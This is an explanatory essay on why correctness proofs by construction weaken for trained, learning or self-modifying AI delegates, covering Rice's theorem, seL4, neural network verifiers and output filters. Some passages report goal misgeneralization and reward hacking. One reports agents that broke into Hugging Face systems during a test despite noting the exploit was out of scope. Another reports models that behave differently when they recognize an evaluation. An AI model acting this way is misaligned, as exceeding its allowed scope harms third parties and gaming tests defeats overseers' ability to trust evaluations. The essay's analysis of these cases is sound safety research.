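# Why guarantees by construction weaken for AI delegates that are trained, keep learning or rewrite themselves

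## What is a guarantee by construction, and how does it get around Rice's theorem?

A guarantee by construction is a proof that a system meets its specification, a written, checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. The builders obtain it by proving that every part meets the specification and that every step of assembly preserves this property. Engineers have built a compiler and an operating-system kernel with such proofs, and some researchers want AI systems built the same way. They want this most when an AI system acts for somebody. The principal is the person or organization that hands over a task with the authority to act, and the delegate is the AI system that receives it.

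An office might hand its payments to an AI delegate that reads incoming invoices, compares them with the office's orders and sends instructions to the bank. Before giving the delegate access to the account, the office would like to know that it will never pay anyone the office has not approved. A month of trial runs gives evidence about that month's invoices, but a proof would also cover invoices nobody has seen yet. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no checker can read a program's code and correctly answer this kind of yes-or-no question for every program.

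### What the theorem rules out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives Rice's theorem in its standard form. A partial computable function is one that some program computes, where the program may run forever on some inputs instead of returning a value. Let P be a set of these functions. If P is neither empty nor the set of all of them, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to P.

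A property is "non-trivial" if P is neither empty nor everything, meaning that some programs have the property and some lack it. It is "semantic" if it depends only on what the program computes, so that two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. For example, "never pays an unapproved account" is semantic if payment instructions count as the program's output. "Has fewer than a hundred lines" is not semantic, and a simple script can check it.

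The proof turns a checker for payments into one that decides whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Alan Turing had already shown in the 1930s that no program can decide this in every case.

1. Suppose that a program C correctly decides, for any program, whether it ever pays an unapproved account.
2. Pick any program *a* and any input *i*. Write a new program *t* which, whatever invoice arrives, first runs *a* on *i*, throws the result away, and then pays an unapproved account.
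3. If *a* runs forever on *i*, then *t* never reaches the payment, and C must pass it. If *a* stops, *t* makes the bad payment, and C must fail it.
4. C's verdict on *t* therefore settles whether *a* halts on *i*. No program can do that for every *a* and *i*, so C cannot exist.

The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. We replace the bad payment with a behaviour that has the property if a program that never returns anything lacks it, and that lacks the property otherwise.

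### "We only need to verify what we build"

Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that takes any program, always finishes and is always right. It doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program, which is often easy. If a ten-line program looks up each payee in the approved list and stops when the name is missing, a competent programmer can prove in an afternoon that it pays nobody else. The theorem also allows a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that takes only programs in a restricted language or programs that come with a proof. Type checkers in ordinary programming languages work like this. They reject some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass.

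The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that the office needs a verdict only on the program that is about to get the bank password, not on every program that anyone could write. The office can insist that the builder write that program in a form that allows a proof. This seems to me a sound reply to the theorem, and hard to dispute.

Rice's theorem also may not apply to today's systems, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that deployed language models, which have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, are not strictly such machines. The limit for them is NP-hardness, meaning that a correct check exists but no known method completes it in reasonable time for every network. This hardly improves the office's position, but it does mean that people who cite Rice against a particular deployed model are citing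 the wrong result.

### An endless family from a finite stock of parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues developed the reply into a general argument about AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and published a fuller version in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume a judge function, a program that receives an input and the AI system's output for it and returns true or false. A system counts as aligned if the judge returns true for every input. By Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned. But suppose the builders start from a finite set of base models, each proven to satisfy the judge, and a finite set of operations for combining models, each proven to preserve that property. Then every system they can assemble in finitely many steps is also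 aligned, by induction on the number of steps. The family of such systems is infinite, but no member needs a separate test, because the record of its assembly serves as its proof.

The induction is valid, and the difficulty lies in finding operations that preserve the property. Suppose the payments delegate consists of modules that run one after another. If no module ever makes a single payment above €1,000, neither does the chain. But if the property is a limit of €1,000 *per day*, two modules that each stay within it can together pay €2,000 in a day, so running modules in sequence does not preserve it. The builders then need a different operation, such as one that passes a running total from module to module, and a new proof that this operation preserves the limit.

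The property that Melo and colleagues carry furthest is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers does too, and the network always returns an answer. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle run all 2^L of them past the judge, which makes alignment "decidable, though intractable". The second word deserves its weight. An invoice of forty characters is 320 bits, which gives about 10^96 cases. (They prefer to have the judge filter each output as it appears.)

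The fixed input length matters as much as the halting. A program could, on input *n*, run another program for *n* steps and make a bad payment only if that program has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but it would be harmless on every input exactly when the other program runs forever. A general test for harmlessness among programs that always halt would therefore again solve the halting problem. The journal version's statement that decidable halting also makes other properties decidable holds only for bounded inputs.

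Even the halting guarantee is fragile. A language model produces text piece by piece until it emits an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, feeding back the results of its actions, and this outer loop has no cut-off unless someone adds one. The judge also applied only to a single output of the model, not to what the loop does over a week. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter, or a built-in parameter that drives the system into a final state that no input can make it leave. They also propose a utility function whose time penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much better because it stops the delegate whatever its goal, while a penalty stops it only if training has produced a system that pursues that utility, which was in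 doubt to begin with. But if an office restarts its delegate every morning with yesterday's notes in memory, the restarts form a new outer loop with no cut-off.

They acknowledge that guaranteed halting only makes alignment a question that a computation could answer, not necessarily in any feasible time, and does not make a system aligned. Gumbau Mezquita objects that they have shown decidability only for one fixed finite system at a time, whereas a general AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever configuration it turns into next. His single-author preprint extends Rice's theorem to self-modification to make this case. The objection has little force against the composition argument as long as the system stays as its builders left it, because that argument does not require a check across all finite machines. It gains force when something changes the system after the proof.

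### What success looks like: the seL4 kernel

The best-known guarantee of this sort outside AI is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, and the proof took 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the 1,200 that start the machine up.

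The team worked through three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed executable one, and the C code. For each neighbouring pair they proved refinement, meaning that every step the more detailed version can take matches a step the more abstract version permits. Refinement carries over from pair to pair, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Most of the labour went into invariants, statements about the kernel's data that hold before and after every call. The team proved more than 150 of them, showing for each that no operation in the kernel breaks it. This is composition in the sense of Melo and colleagues, except that only the individual calls provably finish, while the kernel itself runs for as long as the machine is on. Builders can still prove that a system that never halts will never do a forbidden thing, by showing that every step preserves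 the invariant.

Klein and colleagues put the work on the proof at about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and libraries, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Re-verifying changes also took a lot of work. One new feature touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. The proof has nonetheless kept pace with the code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, and an added proof about the compiled binary that removed the need to trust the compiler.

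The money paid for verification, which found 144 defects that testing had missed in the C code. Student projects and a port to other hardware had turned up 16 before verification began in earnest. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation promotes the kernel, so an independent count would be better evidence. The same page does report defects in configurations without a proof, in the start-up code, and in assumptions about hardware and compiler, all of which lie outside the proof.

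### Four premises

The seL4 case shows what a guarantee by construction needs.

1. Somebody has written the specification down. A cynic might say, as Klein and colleagues themselves remark, that the proof only shows the code to have the same bugs as the specification. They concede the point: nothing in the proof ensures that the specification describes what users expect.
2. Every building step preserves the specification. For seL4 the refinement proofs and the invariants do this work.
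3. The running system is identical to the proved one. A proof for one configuration of seL4 does not carry over to another, and an edit to the code means a new proof.
4. The environment matches the proof's assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them: correct assembly code, hardware that works as the model predicts, a correct start-up, and no device that overwrites the kernel's memory behind the processor's back. Some such list always remains, because a proof relates formal descriptions to each other, and people have to check by other means that the physical machine fits the description.

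The environment premise can assume very little. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel, because its specification covers only how the kernel responds to them. The proof holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. A payments delegate could be protected against dishonest suppliers in the same way if its specification covered only its own payments.

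AI delegates threaten other premises of the guarantee. One is that every building step preserves the specification. Gradient training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through many small automatic adjustments that improve a score on examples, and no adjustment comes with a proof that it preserves a specification. Another premise is that the running system is the same one the proof covers. Learning after deployment threatens this premise because the weights keep changing after the proof is finished. Self-modification, in which the delegate changes its own weights, code, memory, tools or learning procedure, threatens both premises, because the delegate alters the system the proof covers and carries out some of the building steps itself.

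### Outputs and goals

How much this matters depends on what the specification is about. An output contract is a specification that one can check on each output, given its input and a recorded history. The office might require that every payment go to an approved account, match an invoice that it has not yet paid, and keep the day's total under €20,000. Checking the last two conditions requires a record of earlier payments.

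A goal guarantee covers what the delegate is trying to bring about, including in situations that nobody listed beforehand. For example, one payments delegate might try to settle what the office owes, while another tries to empty its queue of invoices. On an ordinary day they make the same payments, and both satisfy the contract. Then a former supplier, still on the approved list, sends a plausible invoice for work it never did. The first delegate asks somebody about it, and the second pays it without breaking any rule. The office can add a rule for this case once somebody thinks of it, but it wanted a delegate that would also handle unforeseen cases.

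The judge function of Melo and colleagues takes an input and an output and returns a verdict, so it has the form of an output contract. They call a system that always passes "aligned", which is correct only if the judge captures everything the principal cares about. They set aside the problem of writing such a judge at the start, and later name it as the main practical difficulty. A goal guarantee therefore has a problem with its written specification, even before training or learning is considered. For example, "try to pay what the office owes" doesn't give a checker a test it can run on a payment instruction.

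## Why does a trained network come without a proof, and can one be added afterwards?

Programmers wrote every line of the seL4 kernel for a reason, and the proof could follow those reasons. Gradient training gives the builders of a neural network a file of numbers that works well on their tests, but no explanation of why it works. An office that wants a proof about such a delegate can try to show that each training step preserves the specification, as the composition argument requires, or it can try to prove something about the finished network.

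### What a gradient step preserves

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. Then it computes the gradient, which lists for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new weights are

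w′ = w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss on the batch and η, the step size, is a small positive number. For a large model the program repeats this a great many times, with a new batch each time.

Calculus guarantees only that, if η is small enough, the step lowers the loss on this batch, by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. The loss on another batch may rise. The formula doesn't include the specification, so a step preserves it only if the examples happen to push the weights that way. Builders can add a penalty for violations to the loss, but the guarantee still covers only the sampled examples.

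Training therefore resembles selection more than construction. It finds a setting of the weights that scores well on the examples, but the loss cannot distinguish between settings that score equally well. A model with two weights is enough to show how much the loss leaves undetermined.

### Two weights and a perfect score

Suppose the office trains a tiny model to propose payments. The input x1 is the amount on the invoice, x2 is the amount on the matching order, both in thousands of euros, and the model proposes w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example the invoice and the order agree, and the correct payment y is that same amount, so x1 = x2 = y. The loss on one example is

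(w1·y + w2·y − y)² = y²(w1 + w2 − 1)².

It is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1, so (1, 0), which pays the amount on the invoice, and (0, 1), which pays for what the office ordered, both fit perfectly.

Because x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the gradient is 2y²(w1 + w2 − 1) for both weights. Every step adds the same amount to both, so w1 − w2 never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). Training from (0.9, −0.3), where the difference is 1.2, ends at (1.1, −0.1). Both models have zero loss, and which one the office got depended only on the starting point.

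Then a supplier sends an invoice for €3,000 against an order for €1,000. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs €2,000. The one with (1.1, −0.1) outputs €3,200, more than the invoice. A million more examples with matching amounts would not change either model, since the loss is already zero. A single example with this mismatch and the correct answer of €1,000 would determine the weights, because only (0, 1) fits both it and the old data.

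The same model also shows how training can break an output contract, such as one that caps the payment at €1,000 when neither the invoice nor the order exceeds that amount. The starting weights (0.9, −0.3) satisfy this contract, since the largest payment they can produce from such inputs is €900. With y = 1 and η = 0.1, the first training step changes the weights to (0.98, −0.22) and the second to (1.028, −0.172). Each step lowers the loss, from 0.16 to about 0.02 overall, but after the second the model proposes €1,028 for a €1,000 invoice with an order amount of zero, which breaks the contract. An induction over training steps could therefore show here only that the loss falls, not that the contract still holds.

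### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this failure in a network that acts, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates the levels, so the agent keeps meeting new ones. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward, and they rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere for the test, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way.

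They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skill carries over to the new setting but its goal does not. Here x1 is "where the coin is" and x2 is "where the level ends", and the two always coincided in the training levels. When they placed the coin at random in a few per cent of those levels, the agent missed it much less often, as the example of the single mismatched invoice suggests. But this fix depended on someone thinking to move the coin. We can also only partly guess what the agent had learned, because "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the same runs.

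Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes this failure from reward hacking, in which the reward fails to capture what people want and the system exploits the gap. The reward in CoinRun was correct in every level the agent saw.

The evidence from language models is more recent and less controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident. One agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This looks like the case of the moved coin. If finishing the task and staying within its scope nearly always went together in training, an agent that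 did both would have earned about the same reward as one that only finished tasks. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody varied one condition at a time as Langosco and colleagues did. Training may also have rewarded some out-of-scope behaviour outright, in which case the reward itself was faulty.

Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whom Großmann also cites, report a more controlled result. They fine-tuned models on texts that describe how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A model that refuses harmful requests gets the same benchmark score as one that refuses them only when they look like a test. An office that relies on a month of trial runs has the same problem if the delegate can recognize a trial run.

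### Proving something about the finished network

Training doesn't produce a proof, but once training stops, the network is an ordinary mathematical function with known numbers in it. A verifier is a program that takes such a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every allowed input. The office's €1,000 contract has this form.

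Most verification work concerns networks built from weighted sums and the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the contract requires y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1.
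2. After ReLU, each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose, so the verifier has to return "don't know". The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x1 and x2. The method did not account for both terms depending on the same inputs, so it added two maxima that can never occur together.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x1 ≥ x2, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. In both cases y ≤ 1, so the contract holds. But each ReLU can require such a split, so a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2^n cases.

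Better verifiers delay splitting by keeping some of the dependence on the inputs. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. If we replace both terms with their lines, the sum is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, so the bound is exactly 1 with no case split. The leading tools use linear bounds like these and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

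A proof obtained in this way covers every input in the allowed set, but only for one setting of the weights, so any later training step requires a new proof.

### How hard the question can get

The 2^n cases reflect the difficulty of the problem itself, not just a weakness of current tools. Großmann cites a result by Katz and colleagues (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode the puzzle of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For a clause such as "A or not B or C", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise, provided the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To exclude values in between, the network also computes, for every input x, the quantity x − ReLU(2x − 1), which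 is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

This describes the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set of 100 networks that encode random puzzles this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the competing tools got all 100 right. Großmann grants that the hardness results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

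Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. They use attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified version in which each position attends only to the other position with the highest score. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text. For the office, the corresponding question is whether any sequence of invoices leads to a forbidden payment. They prove the problem EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the question. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm solves it in less than doubly exponential time.

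The difficulty is that the shortest text a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. In one example, an accepted text must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter, and only certain letters may follow each other. The check only compares neighbouring blocks of number and letter, but the text must contain all 16. With N bits there are 2^N blocks, enough to write down the memory of a simulated computer. A modest-sized transformer can then accept only texts that record a correct run of that computer. The length of the shortest accepted text can grow doubly exponentially with N, and 2^(2^N) already has 309 digits when N is 10. A verifier would have to rule out texts of that length to prove that no bad one exists.

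No deployed delegate reads such texts, because a fixed context window caps the length of its input. Within that cap, anyone who finds a bad input can confirm it by running the network, as with ReLU networks. The result matters more for a delegate that keeps notes from one window to the next, because its effective input has no fixed length.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) cite an even stronger result in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, that verifying transformers is undecidable. The result applies to transformers with softmax attention, where each position takes a weighted average over the others, and it requires unlimited numerical precision. Real hardware rounds numbers, so this result, like Rice's theorem, doesn't strictly apply to a deployed model.

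### What verifiers managed in 2026

The annual competition is a fair guide to what the tools can do. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical instance, the tool must determine whether an image classifier keeps the same label for a single picture when each pixel can change by up to a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. A tool solves an instance by proving that the output condition holds for every allowed input or by finding an allowed input that violates it.

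The winner of the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. That figure flatters the field a little. Ladner and colleagues list 1,080 instances that use sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the winner solved every one of them. Without them its share is 91%. More important for anyone who wants a guarantee, 1,182 of the solved instances ended in a counterexample. The winner proved the required property in 1,982 instances, 59% of the total. A counterexample is useful to the office, since it exposes a fault before a supplier finds it, but it leaves the network without a proof. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how uneven the picture is:

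| Benchmark | Weights | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
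| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 of its instances. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 instances remained open. The comparison is not quite even, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances that a simple method could already prove, and some of the VGGNet16 instances allow changes to only one pixel. Still, the number of weights evidently matters less than the kind of network and the size of the input set. When a network has few input variables, a tool can cover the whole input range. In one benchmark of control systems with two to six state variables, the instances cover every state within fixed bounds, and the winner solved all 12.

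Builders can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network correctly labelled 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66% of the test images, the verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. With a tolerance of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the proved share to 35%. Even on six of these networks, the winning tool exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds for 2,994 of 60,000 questions.

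### How far to trust a verdict of "proved"

For seL4, Isabelle checked every logical step of the proof. The competition has no such check on a claim that a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Otherwise, the other tool's claim of a proof is accepted. So an unsound tool gets caught only if a counterexample exists and somebody finds it.

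On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT collected ten penalties elsewhere for wrong results or missing counterexamples, and it was not entered in the benchmark built to catch unsound verifiers. Its perfect score should probably not count for much until somebody confirms it. The runner-up in the competition, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 main-track instances without a penalty. Its developers produced it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so an office that relied on it would be trusting a proof from a program that an AI system largely wrote. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a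 long-term goal for the competition, and with these it would matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

Rounding is a different kind of problem because many verifiers treat numbers as exact reals, whereas a network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same weights and inputs.

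Earlier editions of the competition dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small margin. This changed the property being tested. A property can hold exactly but fail once the margin is added, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, with no tolerance on the inputs. If the output broke the contract only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count as evidence that another tool's proof was false. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For the others, a proof in exact arithmetic describes a network slightly different from the one that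 runs, which weakens the premise that the running system is identical to the proved one. This matters for outputs right at the limit, but hardly at all when the proved bound leaves a comfortable margin.

### From these networks to a language model

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion, which is more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers on which the winning verifier left more than a third of the questions unanswered. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their sizes. Verifiers improve every year, but even a few years of good progress would not close this gap.

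Size is only part of the problem. The sets of inputs in the competition are also tiny compared with what an office handles. A proof about one photograph and all its near-copies does not cover the next photograph. The sentence benchmark applies the same approach to text. Its designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, used a separate language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier proves that the classifier treats every point in the box alike. But a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the model that turns sentences into numbers. If a payments delegate had such a proof for one supplier's email, the next email could fall outside the proof if the supplier worded it differently.

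Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by first understanding the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the weights what procedure a network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. One can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible list. Someone who knows how its attention finds the largest number can write a much shorter proof, though usually of a weaker bound. The researchers built 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The obstacle was that parts of the weights followed no pattern anyone could describe. The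 proof must assume the worst about each of these parts, and the worst cases compound through the network until the bound is useless. The work gives reason to expect that understanding can replace some exhaustive checking, but it is not known whether this is possible for a model with billions of weights, most of which nobody understands.

Jiang and colleagues go further and replace the network with a readable program. They use C-RASP, a small language that counts symbols in a text and compares the counts. Other researchers have proposed C-RASP as a description of what transformers can learn reliably. To check whether brackets balance, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets and accepts the text if the totals match and at no point have more brackets closed than opened. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has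 strong verification tools. They also search for a C-RASP program that fits a set of examples. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each of their test problems, but no method can succeed on every C-RASP program because the general problem is undecidable.

Jiang and colleagues learn a new C-RASP program from examples instead of translating a trained network, because existing translations work only for a class of idealized transformers. The office would therefore get a different delegate, which comes with a proof but can do much less. That may be a good trade for a narrow job such as matching invoice numbers. But if invoices and orders always agree in the examples, the search can settle on the wrong rule, just as gradient training did, and the verifier will then correctly prove whatever properties that wrong rule has.

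### The condition nobody can write

If the office had a verifier that could settle any question about any network in a second, it could check its output contract. It still couldn't check a goal guarantee, because it would have no condition on inputs and outputs to give the verifier.

In CoinRun, the goal of reaching the coin can be treated as a very long list of behaviours, so that "tries to reach the coin" means "reaches the coin wherever it stands". The game's software records where the coin is, so somebody could write this condition for all levels and give it to the verifier. But they would first have to notice that the coin might move, and once they had, changing a few training levels would also have helped.

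For the payments delegate, the reply fails earlier, because a bill for work that the supplier never did can look exactly like an honest one. No condition on the invoice and the payment alone can separate the two. Großmann gives an example with higher stakes, in which an AI system helps a drug company optimize how two proteins bind. The help is harmless unless some undiscovered pathogen relies on a similar binding, but the request and the answer are the same whether or not such a pathogen exists. The office can reasonably ask the delegate to look for signs of fraud and query whatever seems odd, but nobody knows how to write "seems odd" as a condition over all invoices.

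Großmann concludes more broadly that alignment cannot be reduced to a verifiable property of a model. Much of his argument rests on the claim that human values conflict and change, and that AI systems alter them. This argument is weaker for an office that knows quite well what it wants from its payments. He also accepts that narrow, explicit targets can be met under restricted conditions, and his example, an agent limited to approved actions, is an output contract. The office's difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the goal and the goal never changed.

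In the two-weight model, "pays what was ordered" can be written as a condition on the weights themselves, w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, and anyone can check it by reading two numbers. This works because the office knows that w1 multiplies the invoice and w2 the order. In a language model no single weight has a meaning like that, and nobody can yet say which pattern among billions of weights would amount to trying to settle a debt.

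## Which guarantees hold whatever weights training produces?

Some properties of a network's output do not depend on its weights. When builders prove such a property for every possible setting of the weights, training cannot break the guarantee, because each training step only takes the network from one setting that the proof covers to another.

### A cap that training cannot move

Melo and colleagues give a small example. A network looks at a picture and outputs a number for its confidence that the picture shows a cat. The training labels are all 0 or 1, but a network made of weighted sums can still output 1.7 or −3 for a new picture, and neither makes sense as a probability. One remedy is to pass the last number, z, through the sigmoid function

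σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Since e^(−z) is always positive, the denominator is always greater than 1, and the result lies between 0 and 1. The weights influence only z, so the proof doesn't need to mention them. (In 32-bit arithmetic σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so on real hardware the range includes its endpoints.)

The two-weight payment model broke its €1,000 cap after two training steps. If the builders add a clip, which replaces any output above €1,000 with €1,000, no weights can break the cap. But the payment can still be wrong. The order amount in that example was zero, so the office owed nothing, and the clipped model would still pay €1,000.

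This approach relaxes two of the four premises of a construction guarantee. The training steps no longer have to preserve anything, and the running system's weights may differ from those of the proved system, as long as the clip stays in place. The office still needs a written specification and an environment that matches the proof's assumptions.

### The output filter

Melo and colleagues extend the idea to any output contract. Their filter runs the model and checks its output with the judge function. If the function accepts the output, the filter returns it. Otherwise, the filter returns a dummy output that the builders know the function accepts for this input. The proof has two cases, an output the function has just accepted and the dummy, and neither depends on the weights.

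For the payments delegate, the dummy output could be "pay nothing and send the invoice to a clerk". The filter works if the model and the judge both finish and every input has at least one acceptable output. The last condition can fail if the office forbids payments to unapproved accounts and also requires the delegate to pay every invoice within thirty days. On the thirtieth day, no output satisfies both rules for an unpaid invoice from an unapproved supplier, so no dummy exists. Prohibitions can usually be combined because doing nothing satisfies all of them, but doing nothing is not acceptable for a delegate that is landing an aeroplane.

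The filter has to run the judge on every output, and the dummy is often less useful than a good answer. A badly trained model behind a filter would comply with the contract by never paying anyone. Melo and colleagues also point out that the same construction can produce a provably misaligned system, because it enforces the verdicts of whatever judge the builders put in.

### Networks that cannot overreact

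A filter checks one output at a time, but some useful properties depend on how the outputs for neighbouring inputs compare. The office might use an image classifier to sort scanned invoices into "genuine" and "suspicious", and it would want the verdict to stay the same if the scanner picks up a little dust. The verifiers in the annual competition check this kind of property separately for each image, which often takes a lot of computation.

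Certified training reduces the computation these checks need. It computes an upper bound on the worst loss near each training example and trains the network to lower that bound (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the paper cited here, compared methods across the whole trade-off between provable robustness and ordinary accuracy, and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers had claimed. Proofs about networks trained this way still cover only one setting of the weights.

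A Lipschitz-bounded network has a built-in limit on its sensitivity. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L times d. When functions run one after another, these limits multiply. If one layer stretches distances at most twofold and the next at most threefold, together they stretch them at most sixfold. A network whose layers each have a limit of 1 therefore also has a limit of 1, however many layers it has. This is the earlier composition argument applied to layers.

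Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then apply a function such as ReLU. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the builders only have to stop the matrices from stretching anything. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to do this in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. A penalty in the loss can pull the matrices towards this limit, but it doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

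A safer way is to let training adjust a table of numbers, θ, that can take any values, and to compute the matrix from θ with a formula that produces only permitted matrices. The guarantee then holds whatever values training gives θ. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. If θ has two rows and two columns, the result is always a rotation, which preserves lengths, and training can change only its angle.

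Builders can also change the training algorithm so that each update moves from one permitted matrix to another. They can then prove by induction that the bound holds after every training step, which ordinary gradient training did not allow.

### From a margin to a certificate

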